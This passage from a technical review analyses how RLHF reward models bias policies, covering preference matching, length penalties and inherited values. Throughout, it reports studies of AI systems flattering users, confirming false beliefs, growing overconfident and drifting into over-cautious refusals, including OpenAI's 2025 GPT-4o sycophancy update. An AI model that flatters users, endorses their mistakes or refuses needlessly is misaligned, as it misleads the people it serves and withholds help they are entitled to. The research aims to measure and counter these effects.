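Pure preference matching failed on real text. When Xiao and colleagues used it to train a small model, OPT-1.3B, the model struggled to write natural sentences, and its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. The reference policy was necessary because it gave the gibberish almost no probability. Once it cancels out, only the reward model can penalise these strings, and it was not trained on gibberish.

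A milder form of the problem affects sensible text. Preference matching sets the odds between individual texts, so an opinion with three times as many phrasings gets three times the probability if every phrasing gets the same score. Matching people's opinions would require adding up the probabilities of all the texts that express each opinion.

The researchers therefore applied the new term only to answers above a threshold probability under the reference policy and kept the usual KL penalty for the rest. They trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B with PPO, using reward models fitted to a public dataset of human comparisons. To test the result, they generated two answers to each test prompt and compared the policy's relative probabilities for the pair with the reward model's preference between them. A divergence of zero would be a perfect match. These are the settings behind the improvements of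 29 and 41 per cent that the paper highlights:

| Model and method | Divergence from the reward model | Entropy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary RLHF | 2.23 | 1.05 | 108 |
| Llama-2-7B, preference matching | 1.57 | 0.79 | 254 |
| OPT-1.3B, ordinary RLHF | 1.16 | 1.85 | 110 |
| OPT-1.3B, preference matching | 0.68 | 1.71 | 229 |

The policies matched the reward model more closely, though still far from exactly. But entropy fell in both models even though the new term rewards it, and answers more than doubled in length. The researchers suggest that the threshold concentrated the policy on answers above it. The experiment supports the claim that the reference policy distorts the match between a policy and its reward model, but it provides no evidence that the practical method restores variety. Because it measured the policies against the reward model, it also can't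 show whether they came closer to what people prefer.

### When matching is the wrong goal

The case for cancelling the reference policy assumes that a policy should reproduce the spread of people's preferences. That is reasonable in one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, where a restaurant chain wants to know how many customers would like a vegan dish. They limit the requirement to prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste.

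For a factual question, the cancellation can make the policy less accurate. Suppose the reference policy gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time and annotators recognize it as better 90 per cent of the time. Preference matching takes the policy to 90 per cent, which multiplies its errors by ten. Ordinary RLHF at $\beta = 1$ combines odds of 99 to 1 with odds of 9 to 1 and reaches 99.9 per cent. Preference matching does worse because it discards the reference policy's tendency, which was good evidence about the right answer. Even typicality bias would help here, since it would strengthen that tendency. If the policy were confidently wrong, cancellation would help and typicality bias would do harm.

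Annotators' preferences can be ambiguous in matters of taste too. When 60 per cent prefer one joke, the other 40 per cent may have a different sense of humour, or everyone may find it hard to choose between the two. The Bradley-Terry score is the same in both cases, but only the first involves different groups of people to serve.

### Too uniform or too diverse

A policy isn't always too uniform, even where the spread of answers is the goal. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt agree, both for four small instruction-tuned models and for people. They divided each model's rate by the human rate, so a ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform and a ratio below 1 means it is too diverse.

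The models answered three large opinion surveys as members of given demographic groups. Three of the four models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while Qwen3.5-2B was close to human variety at 0.99 to 1.10. The researchers also compared the models' programs with accepted human solutions to coding problems, measuring structural similarity instead of exact agreement. Both Qwen models were too diverse and both Gemma models were too uniform, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

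Qwen3.5-4B's output therefore varied less than people's on surveys and more than people's on code. According to the formula, a reward for familiar text would reduce this variety, moving the model further from human variety on surveys and closer to it on code, though nobody has tested this with a reward model. Some of the extra variety in code may come from failed attempts, because the comparison included any program that could be parsed.

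Further supervised fine-tuning on human answers could move the ratio either way. Small training sets raised Qwen3.5-2B's ratio from 0.99 to as high as 2.22 on one survey. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, every model came within 10 per cent of the human level on all three surveys. However, more data can't remove a gap that the training objective creates. Skobelev and colleagues note that in KL-regularized training, the direction of that gap depends on the reward, the reference policy and the human target together.

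A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give answers in the wrong proportions. For example, a model that splits 80/20 on a question where people split 20/80 has the same level of agreement as people do, 68 per cent. A bonus for familiar text would make that model worse, but it would improve one that splits 60/40 where people split 80/20. Choosing the sign of $\alpha$ therefore requires comparing the model's answers with people's on each prompt.

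## Sycophancy: one reward model, two directions

A reward model can favour agreeing with the user on one question and correcting them on another, so the same training run may make a policy more sycophantic on some prompts and less so on others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Their covariance theorem relates the change in a trait to the reward model's scores for the reference policy's answers.

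### Scoring agreement and correction

The experiment starts from factual questions, many from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The researchers added pressure by having the user either tentatively suggest an answer or reject the assistant's first answer and ask whether it is sure. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can.

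For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. On about 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the supportive answers scored higher on average than the accuracy-first ones. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user had challenged an earlier answer.

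These reward models therefore scored correction higher more often than not, but on about a third of the prompts they would reward a policy for confirming a mistake. The exact share is uncertain because the answers were written to instructions, and an instruction to support the user probably produces a warmer and more assertive style, which a reward model might score higher whether or not the answer confirms a mistake. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contained no mistake. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. In one of the prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreement ought to score higher.

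### The sign test

The researchers then tested whether the gap in scores predicts behaviour. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on a different model, a version of Llama 3 with supervised fine-tuning but no reward training. As N grew, the sycophancy rate (how often the selected answer agreed with the user) rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. The paper plots these rates as curves but doesn't give numbers for particular values of N.

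The result is more impressive because the gap came from other models' answers, while the theorem covers only scores on the policy's own answers. The sign still carried over, perhaps because on some questions these reward models fail to recognize a good correction, whichever model writes it.

However, the test varied the prompts and kept the policy fixed. Whether the same reward model would harm one policy and help another depends on how often each agrees by default. The log-odds formula gives a prediction. Take an invented reward model that raises the log-odds of agreement by 2 on 35 per cent of prompts and lowers them by 2 on the rest, and suppose each policy starts at the same rate on every prompt:

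| Agreement before training | After, where the reward favours agreement | After, where it favours correction | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 20% | 65% | 3% | 25% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% | 39% |
| 80% | 97% | 35% | 57% |

On average, the first two policies become more sycophantic and the last two become less sycophantic. A policy that seldom agrees with false beliefs has little room to improve on the prompts where the reward favours correction, and a lot of room to get worse on the others. Real policies differ at least this much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 models agreed with users when they should have corrected or questioned them at rates from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent.

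Shapira and colleagues found that a version of the Llama model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one over the full set of prompts, even though the gap was negative on most of them. The calculation may also explain this result, since a few large increases could outweigh many small decreases. But the PPO version was a ready-made public model, and it may not have been trained on any of the three rewards they measured.

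### From annotators' choices to a reward gap

A gap in scores between agreement and correction should be traceable to annotators' choices. The comparisons that matter are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects. Write $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ for the probability that an annotator prefers the agreeing answer $y_1$ to the correcting answer $y_0$. The mixed-pair statistic is the average log-odds of that choice:

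$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\operatorname{logit} P(y_1 \succ y_0)\big],$$

with $y_1$ drawn from the reference policy's agreeing answers and $y_0$ from its correcting ones. If the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the annotators' preferences exactly, $B$ equals the gap in mean scores, $\bar r_1 - \bar r_0$, whose sign gives the direction of change under weak optimization.

$B$ can be negative even when most annotators prefer agreement, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. For example, most of a policy's agreeing answers might be mild concessions that usually beat a correction, while a few endorse something dangerous and almost never win.

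Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible no matter how often agreement wins, but at high win rates it requires extremely lopsided preferences. If agreement won 90 per cent of comparisons in an example built like this one, the unpopular answers would have to lose at odds of more than a billion billion to one. The exception therefore matters in practice mainly when the majority for agreement is modest.

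Annotators' preferences can also be too inconsistent for any set of scores to reproduce. The paper gives an example with four answers in which $B$ is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. The researchers therefore prove a weaker guarantee. Suppose every win rate on mixed pairs, real or predicted, lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the reward model's predictions are off by $\varepsilon$ on average. Then

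$$\bar r_1 - \bar r_0 \;\ge\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

If win rates are between 10 and 90 per cent and the average error is two percentage points, a positive gap is certain only when $B$ exceeds 0.22.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though no feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Even an effect of that size could matter, because a preference of 56 to 44 corresponds to a score difference of 0.24, and at $\beta = 0.05$ the exact solution would turn a 20 per cent rate of agreement into 97 per cent.

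Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's data, the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to capture diverse values. When the user had made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

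That contrast fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that raters who write the prompts themselves produce more sycophantic rewards, because they share the mistakes in their prompts. The support is weak, since the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and raters.

### A penalty fitted to the policy

If the bias in the comparisons can't be removed, the reward can be corrected afterwards. Shapira and colleagues use the penalty that keeps agreement at its pre-training rate, but only where it is positive. They subtract

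$$\lambda = \max\!\left\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The maximum matters on prompts where the reward already favours correction. There the logarithm is negative, and without the cut-off the "penalty" would become a bonus for agreement and undo an improvement.

Both $m_1$ and $m_0$ are averages over the reference policy's own answers, so the penalty is a complementary bias fitted to that policy. Suppose a reward model scores every correction 0, one policy's agreeing answers 1, and a second policy's more polished agreeing answers 2. At $\beta = 0.5$, the penalties are 1 and 2. If a developer trained the second policy with the first policy's penalty, agreement would still earn a one-point bonus, and an initial agreement rate of 20 per cent would rise to 65 per cent.

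The size of the penalty depends on how a policy's answers score, not on how often it agrees. A policy that confirmed 80 per cent of false beliefs before training would still confirm 80 per cent afterwards. Lowering that rate to a target would require a further penalty that depends on how often the policy agrees.

Using the penalty also requires detecting agreement and knowing that the user's belief is false. Any detector will make errors that training can exploit. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of compute, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version with one penalty for all false-belief prompts. This version only guarantees that agreement doesn't rise on average, so it can still rise on individual prompts.

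The researchers proved that their correction changes the ordinary result of RLHF as little as possible, but they did not train a policy with it. In the closest experiment, reported in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier on a reward model's internal activations to score sycophancy, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They then used best-of-N, with N up to 32, to choose a chatbot's comments on 300 poems. Increasing N made the comments depend more on whether the user claimed to like the poem when they used the original reward, but less when they used the modified one.

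This is good evidence that a penalty can reverse the direction of selection. It does not test the claim of minimality, because Papadatos and Freedman based the size of their penalty on the spread of the scores and did not calculate how much was needed to stop agreement from rising.

### Does selection predict training?

In theory, best-of-N and training can move a trait in opposite directions, and there is some evidence that they do. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to run best-of-N, up to N = 32, on a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Biased feedback on users' favourite texts became more common. Giving wrong answers to match a user's belief became less common, and so did mimicry, in which the assistant repeats a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. Biased feedback and mimicry both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

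With the same reward model, mimicry fell under selection but rose under training. The two procedures had different starting models and training prompts, so the policy could have contributed to the difference as well as the method. In another test, the researchers instructed Claude 1.3 to be sycophantic about common misconceptions, and selection with the Claude 2 reward model made its answers more truthful. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the selected answers were still sycophantic at N = 4,096, compared with about 25 per cent under an ideal reward that always preferred the truth.

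Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using another language model as the judge instead of a reward model. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one run used a grading rubric that emphasized the value and another used a rubric that emphasized its opposite. The rubric emphasizing social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent in the runs that emphasized the values, 36.9 per cent in the runs that emphasized their opposites, and 37.9 per cent with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two averages had grown from 0.3 points at step 10. For all 20 values, inappropriate agreement was higher in the run that emphasized the value than in the run that emphasized its opposite.

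Opposite biases therefore moved one policy slightly in opposite directions, as the formula predicts. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to reward sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values gave both positive and negative gaps. The experiment used only one starting policy, so it can't show whether a habitually agreeable model would have responded differently.

The direction of change does differ between model families. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three open families through their training stages and measured how often they gave up a correct answer under pressure. All three base models often did. Training on preferences lowered the rate for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, but direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, raised it by 3.3 points for OLMo 3. In every family, emotional validation and indirectness jumped during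 supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training. The families also used different preference data, so their starting habits may not explain why the directions differed.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

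OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific about the rewards. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. The post describes all of this as an early assessment.

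On that account, the primary reward acted as a complementary bias, and diluting it was enough to increase sycophancy, even if the combined reward still penalised agreement. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off agreeing answers and the ratings add one point. With weights of 90 and 10 per cent, the net penalty is 0.8 points, and with weights of 70 and 30 it is 0.4. At $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that agreed half the time before training would end up agreeing 17 per cent of the time in the first case and 31 per cent in the second. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI published neither its weights nor any measured rates.

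The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, which can affect sycophancy even if the reward stays the same. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points.

OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy at the time. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' response.

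## Response length: rewards built to counter a habit

Reward models have favoured long answers since RLHF was first used on language models. To counter this, some developers filter the comparison data, some subtract points for every word, and some edit the finished reward model. Length therefore offers the most direct evidence of what happens when developers deliberately bias the reward against a policy's habit.

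### How far reward models overvalue padding

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. They had a language model lengthen answers, then rewrite each longer answer back into a plain version, so that both versions carried any traces of rewriting. They did the same for lists, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement. Four reward models and three general-purpose language models compared the versions, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait.

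The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs and the version with a list in 89.5 per cent. These figures, which the paper calls skew, don't show a bias alone, because people may share the preference. People also liked lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Disagreement averaged 39.4 per cent over all five traits. Responses with more of a trait tended to win slightly less often among people (a correlation of −0.12) but more often under a strong reward model (+0.36).

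Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on counterexamples that ranked a good answer above a worse one rewritten to show the trait. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement over length fell by only 3.4 points, while disagreement over lists rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent and over flattering agreement from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent. The reward models had not overvalued either of those two traits before, so the counterexamples created a bias where there had been little or none. The researchers did not train any policies with these reward models.

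### Reward models that mark down correct long answers

Some recent reward models have also overcorrected for length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution equally often whether or not it is padded.

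The oldest of the five, based on the DeBERTa network, usually picked the correct solution when it was padded but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer reward models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. A 477-word solution is too long for a grade-school problem, so some penalty is reasonable, but it should not outweigh correctness.

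The effect of either bias on a policy can be worked out with a counterpart of the log-odds formula. Suppose the lengths of a policy's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the reward model adds $c$ points per word. Multiplying the curve by $e^{c\ell/\beta}$, where $\ell$ is the length, gives another bell curve with the same spread and a new mean:

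$$\mu^* = \mu + \frac{c\,s^2}{\beta}.$$

Take an ideal length of 200 words, $\beta = 1$, $s = 50$ and a bonus or penalty of 0.02 points per word:

| Policy | Average before training | With the bonus | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy | 300 words | 350 words | 250 words |
| Terse | 100 words | 150 words | 50 words |

A reward model like the DeBERTa one would make the wordy policy worse and the terse one better. One that penalizes length would do the reverse, and on a maths problem the terse policy might start to leave out steps it needs. The size of the shift in length depends on how much a policy's answers vary in length, not on how long they are. Doubling the spread quadruples the shift, and a policy whose answers are all equally long doesn't shift.

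A reward model's length bias can also look different when measured on a policy's own answers. Lamparth and colleagues ran the same five reward models on answers from a small policy, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval, which contains general instructions, three of the four newer reward models gave slightly higher scores to longer answers to the same prompt, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13. On GSM8K, the correlations for all four newer models were within 0.03 of zero. These correlations reflect both bias and real differences in quality. Even so, a penalty on 477-word solutions is a poor guide to how these reward models would affect the length of this policy's answers.

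### A length penalty during training

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a deliberate counter-bias in full training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps at $\beta = 0.02$, using one of the newer reward models from the maths test. They subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from each score, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

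They then gave the policies multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and trivia questions from TriviaQA. For the trivia questions, the policies had to write their own answers and state how likely each answer was to be right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
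| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. At $\lambda = 8$, answers were 34 tokens shorter than without the penalty and multiple-choice accuracy held steady, but trivia accuracy dropped by 15 points while confidence rose by 4. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the starting levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

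The researchers call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias shifts optimization pressure to another, here from length to confidence. The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence for that explanation. Most of the extra overconfidence comes from lost accuracy, and the researchers did not test whether the scores depended more on confidence under the penalty or whether the policies refused more questions. Results also varied widely between seeds. At $\lambda = 8$, the 95 per cent interval for trivia accuracy runs from 29 to 52 per cent.

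Training without a penalty raised the policy's average response length by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens during training. The smaller penalty, 4, brought the average back to roughly its starting point, and the accompanying loss of trivia accuracy could be chance. The larger penalty, 8, took the average 22 tokens below the starting point, and only this penalty clearly reduced accuracy. The smaller penalty appears to have roughly cancelled the reward model's bias toward longer answers, and the larger one to have overcorrected, although nobody established the ideal length for these prompts.

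Longer training would probably have shortened the answers further. If the scores enter the exact solution unscaled, $\lambda = 8$ at $\beta = 0.02$ multiplies an answer's odds by $e^4$, about 55, for each token removed. The solution would then consist of extremely short answers unless the reward model lowered their scores just as steeply.

### Why the side effects depend on the policy

A length penalty changes other traits because they vary together with length in the policy's own answers. If length and a second trait $g$ jointly follow a bell curve in the reference policy, then a reward of $c$ points per unit of length changes the average of $g$ by

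$$\frac{c}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g,\ \text{length}),$$

compared with training on the same scores without it. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that models write longer answers when they are unsure, because they hedge and qualify. In such a policy, length and confidence have a negative covariance, so a length penalty raises confidence even if the reward model doesn't care about confidence at all. In a policy that pads its answers with assurances, the same penalty would lower confidence.

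The side effect seems to vary in practice. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, policies trained with the same kind of penalty drifted into over-cautious refusals, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence. That study gave examples of the drift but did not measure it against training without the penalty.

The covariance formula also explains the proof that a fixed test set cannot show whether a correction will help. In the proof, the true reward is quality, and the reward model adds equal weights for length and for a second bias. The correction removes the weight for length. The four reference policies differ only in how length varies with the other two traits. At $\beta = 1$, with 0.1 standing in for any small positive number, the correction has these effects:

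| Covariance of length with the second bias | Covariance of length with quality | Change in the second bias | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Quality improves when the policy's longer answers tend to be its worse ones, and falls when they tend to be better. The fixed test set can't be used to estimate these covariances because it contains other answers, in which the traits are unrelated. The paper counts any shift in a second bias as redirection, even a welcome one. In the third row, the second bias shrinks, and the harm comes from the loss of quality.

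### Corrections that pass their own test

Published corrections can fail in this way. Lamparth and colleagues retested two of them by using the five reward models to select the best of 64 answers from the small Llama policy.

The first correction fits a single curve of score against length to the answers from all prompts, then subtracts it from the scores. As intended, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, after the correction, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K. On AlpacaEval, three of the four had a stronger length preference than before. One reward model's choices on GSM8K fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent correct.

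The second correction, from Fein and colleagues, removes the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long from short answers to the same question. On AlpacaEval, this brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models. For four of them, the newly selected answers had length-adjusted win rates of 51.5 to 54.4 per cent against the original selections.

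For the fifth, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, the new selections won only 46.2 per cent. This model was the only one of the five that had favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval before the correction. That preference may have been a complementary bias for this policy, in which case removing it did harm. But one reward model is weak evidence, and the adjusted win rate is itself somewhat sensitive to length.

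### One edited reward model, two policies

Liu and colleagues edit only a reward model's last layer, which turns internal activations into a score. For each of seven traits, including length, confidence and sycophancy, their method finds the direction in the activations that varies with the trait and reduces the layer's weight along it. An edit of strength 1 removes the linear link between trait and score. A stronger edit creates a bias in the opposite direction. The method sometimes uses one, such as an edit of strength 1.5 for length in one reward model.

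The reward model the researchers used in their training runs had a severe length bias. They collected 1,000 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the shorter answer, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted. The original reward model matched people's preferences on 20 per cent of these pairs, and the edited version matched them on 56 per cent.

Besides length and quality, the researchers measured how often Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B gave needlessly verbose or sycophantic answers to 100 new prompts, before training and after 80 rounds with each version:

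| Policy and reward | Quality | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen, original reward | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen, edited reward | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama, before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama, original reward | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama, edited reward | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Both policies were wordy from the start, so the original bias reinforced an existing habit in each. It raised needless verbosity by 21 points for Qwen but only 4 for Llama. A constant bonus for verbosity should have moved them by similar amounts, because their starting rates of 53 and 66 per cent leave almost the same room for change. The two policies' answers may have varied in length by different amounts, or the reward model may have scored their long answers differently. Chance could also explain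 part of the gap, since each rate has a standard error of nearly five points.

Removing the bias from the reward raised quality only for Qwen, the policy the bias had damaged most. After training with the edited reward, Qwen's answers were 11 words longer than at the start, and Llama's were 10 words shorter. The two policies thus moved in opposite directions under the same reward model, but the changes are too small to be strong evidence.

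The contrast in quality did not appear with best-of-N selection. When the reward model chose among 256 answers, the edit shortened the selected answers by 37 words for Qwen and 42 for Llama, but barely changed the quality of either. The difference between the policies therefore seems to have arisen during training.

### Setting the strength of a counter-bias

Measurements on the trained policies can distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, which a fixed test set cannot do. Lamparth and colleagues prove that it is enough to train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then compare their true reward and their levels of every other suspected bias. The proof is short because the three outcomes are defined by these differences. In practice, developers rarely have the true reward, and a trait that nobody measures can still shift. The researchers surveyed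 30 published works on corrections, and none reported all the necessary measurements.

A developer can sometimes estimate the effect of correcting a reward without training. If the test answers come from the reference policy and $\beta$ is known, the developer can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, to estimate how each trained policy would behave. The estimates become unreliable when a trained policy would mostly give answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

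The researchers recommend repeating a correction at partial strengths to tell whether it was too strong or removed something of value. Some weaker version will improve on no correction in the first case but not in the second. The three penalty settings in the GRPO experiment are a crude version of this test. Trivia accuracy was no higher with the smaller penalty than with none, so that measure gives no evidence of a helpful penalty strength. But trivia accuracy doesn't capture what readers gain from a more concise answer.

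A length penalty improves a policy as long as its longer answers to a given prompt tend to be worse than its shorter ones. But once the penalty has removed the padding, the answers that are still long are more likely to need their extra steps or caveats, and the same penalty starts to remove useful content. If it removes expressions of doubt first, the policy becomes overconfident as well as brief.

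## Values that reward models take from their base model

Reward models learn preferences for length and agreement largely from the comparisons they are trained on, but they can also inherit preferences from their base model. Developers rarely train a reward model from scratch. They start from an existing language model, usually replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score, and then train the result on comparisons. If they build the policy from the same language model, the policy and the reward model may start with the same values, and training would then strengthen those values in the policy.

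Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give strong evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models inherit values from their base models. They trained reward models but no policies, so the effect on a policy remains an inference.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Their main method was exhaustive token search, in which they gave a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and computed a score for every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, but only among those a single token long. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had used the method on two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of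 "Freedom".

To measure this contrast, the researchers used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. Agency words concern individual goals, such as freedom, success and ability. Communion words concern relationships, such as love, family and friendship. The researchers ranked these words by the scores they received from ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, using 54 wordings of the question. Half the wordings asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

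When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a reward model that simply favoured certain words would rank them highly for either question. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages were about four tenths of a standard deviation apart.

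The Llama-based reward models lean toward agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based ones. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Llama-based models had on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

A second set of word lists, for five moral concerns, gave less clear results. On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models favoured words for authority and fairness, and Gemma-based ones favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction. This is odd if they reflect values, because a reward model that favours loyalty on the positive questions should not also favour it as the worst thing in the world.

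Comparing the ten reward models can't by itself separate the base model's influence from that of size or training data. Three developers made eight of the models, and three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion.

### The reward that turns one model into another

The same split appears in the language models. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama ranked agency words higher on the positive questions and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed on the negative questions. This held for both the instruction-tuned versions and those trained only to predict text. A policy built from either family would therefore have a default tendency in the same direction as that family's reward models.

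The researchers also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. The exact solution of KL-regularized training, rearranged for the score, gives the reward that would turn one model, $\pi_1$, into another, $\pi_2$:

$$r_{1\to 2}(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)} + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every answer. This is the implicit reward between the two models.

Suppose the first model answers "love" 80 per cent of the time and "freedom" 20 per cent, and the second model has these percentages reversed. At $\beta = 1$, the implicit reward for "freedom" is $\log 16 \approx 2.8$ higher than for "love". Training the first model on this reward yields exactly the second model. Training the second model on the same reward would raise its odds of answering "freedom" from 4:1 to 64:1, a probability of about 98 per cent.

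The raw ratio is a poor guide to what distinguishes real models, because it can be enormous for tokens that neither would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\pi_1(y)+\pi_2(y)\big)\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)}.$$

To check the weighted score, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the score recovered those words. The weighted score describes the difference between two models, but it is no longer the reward that would turn one into the other.

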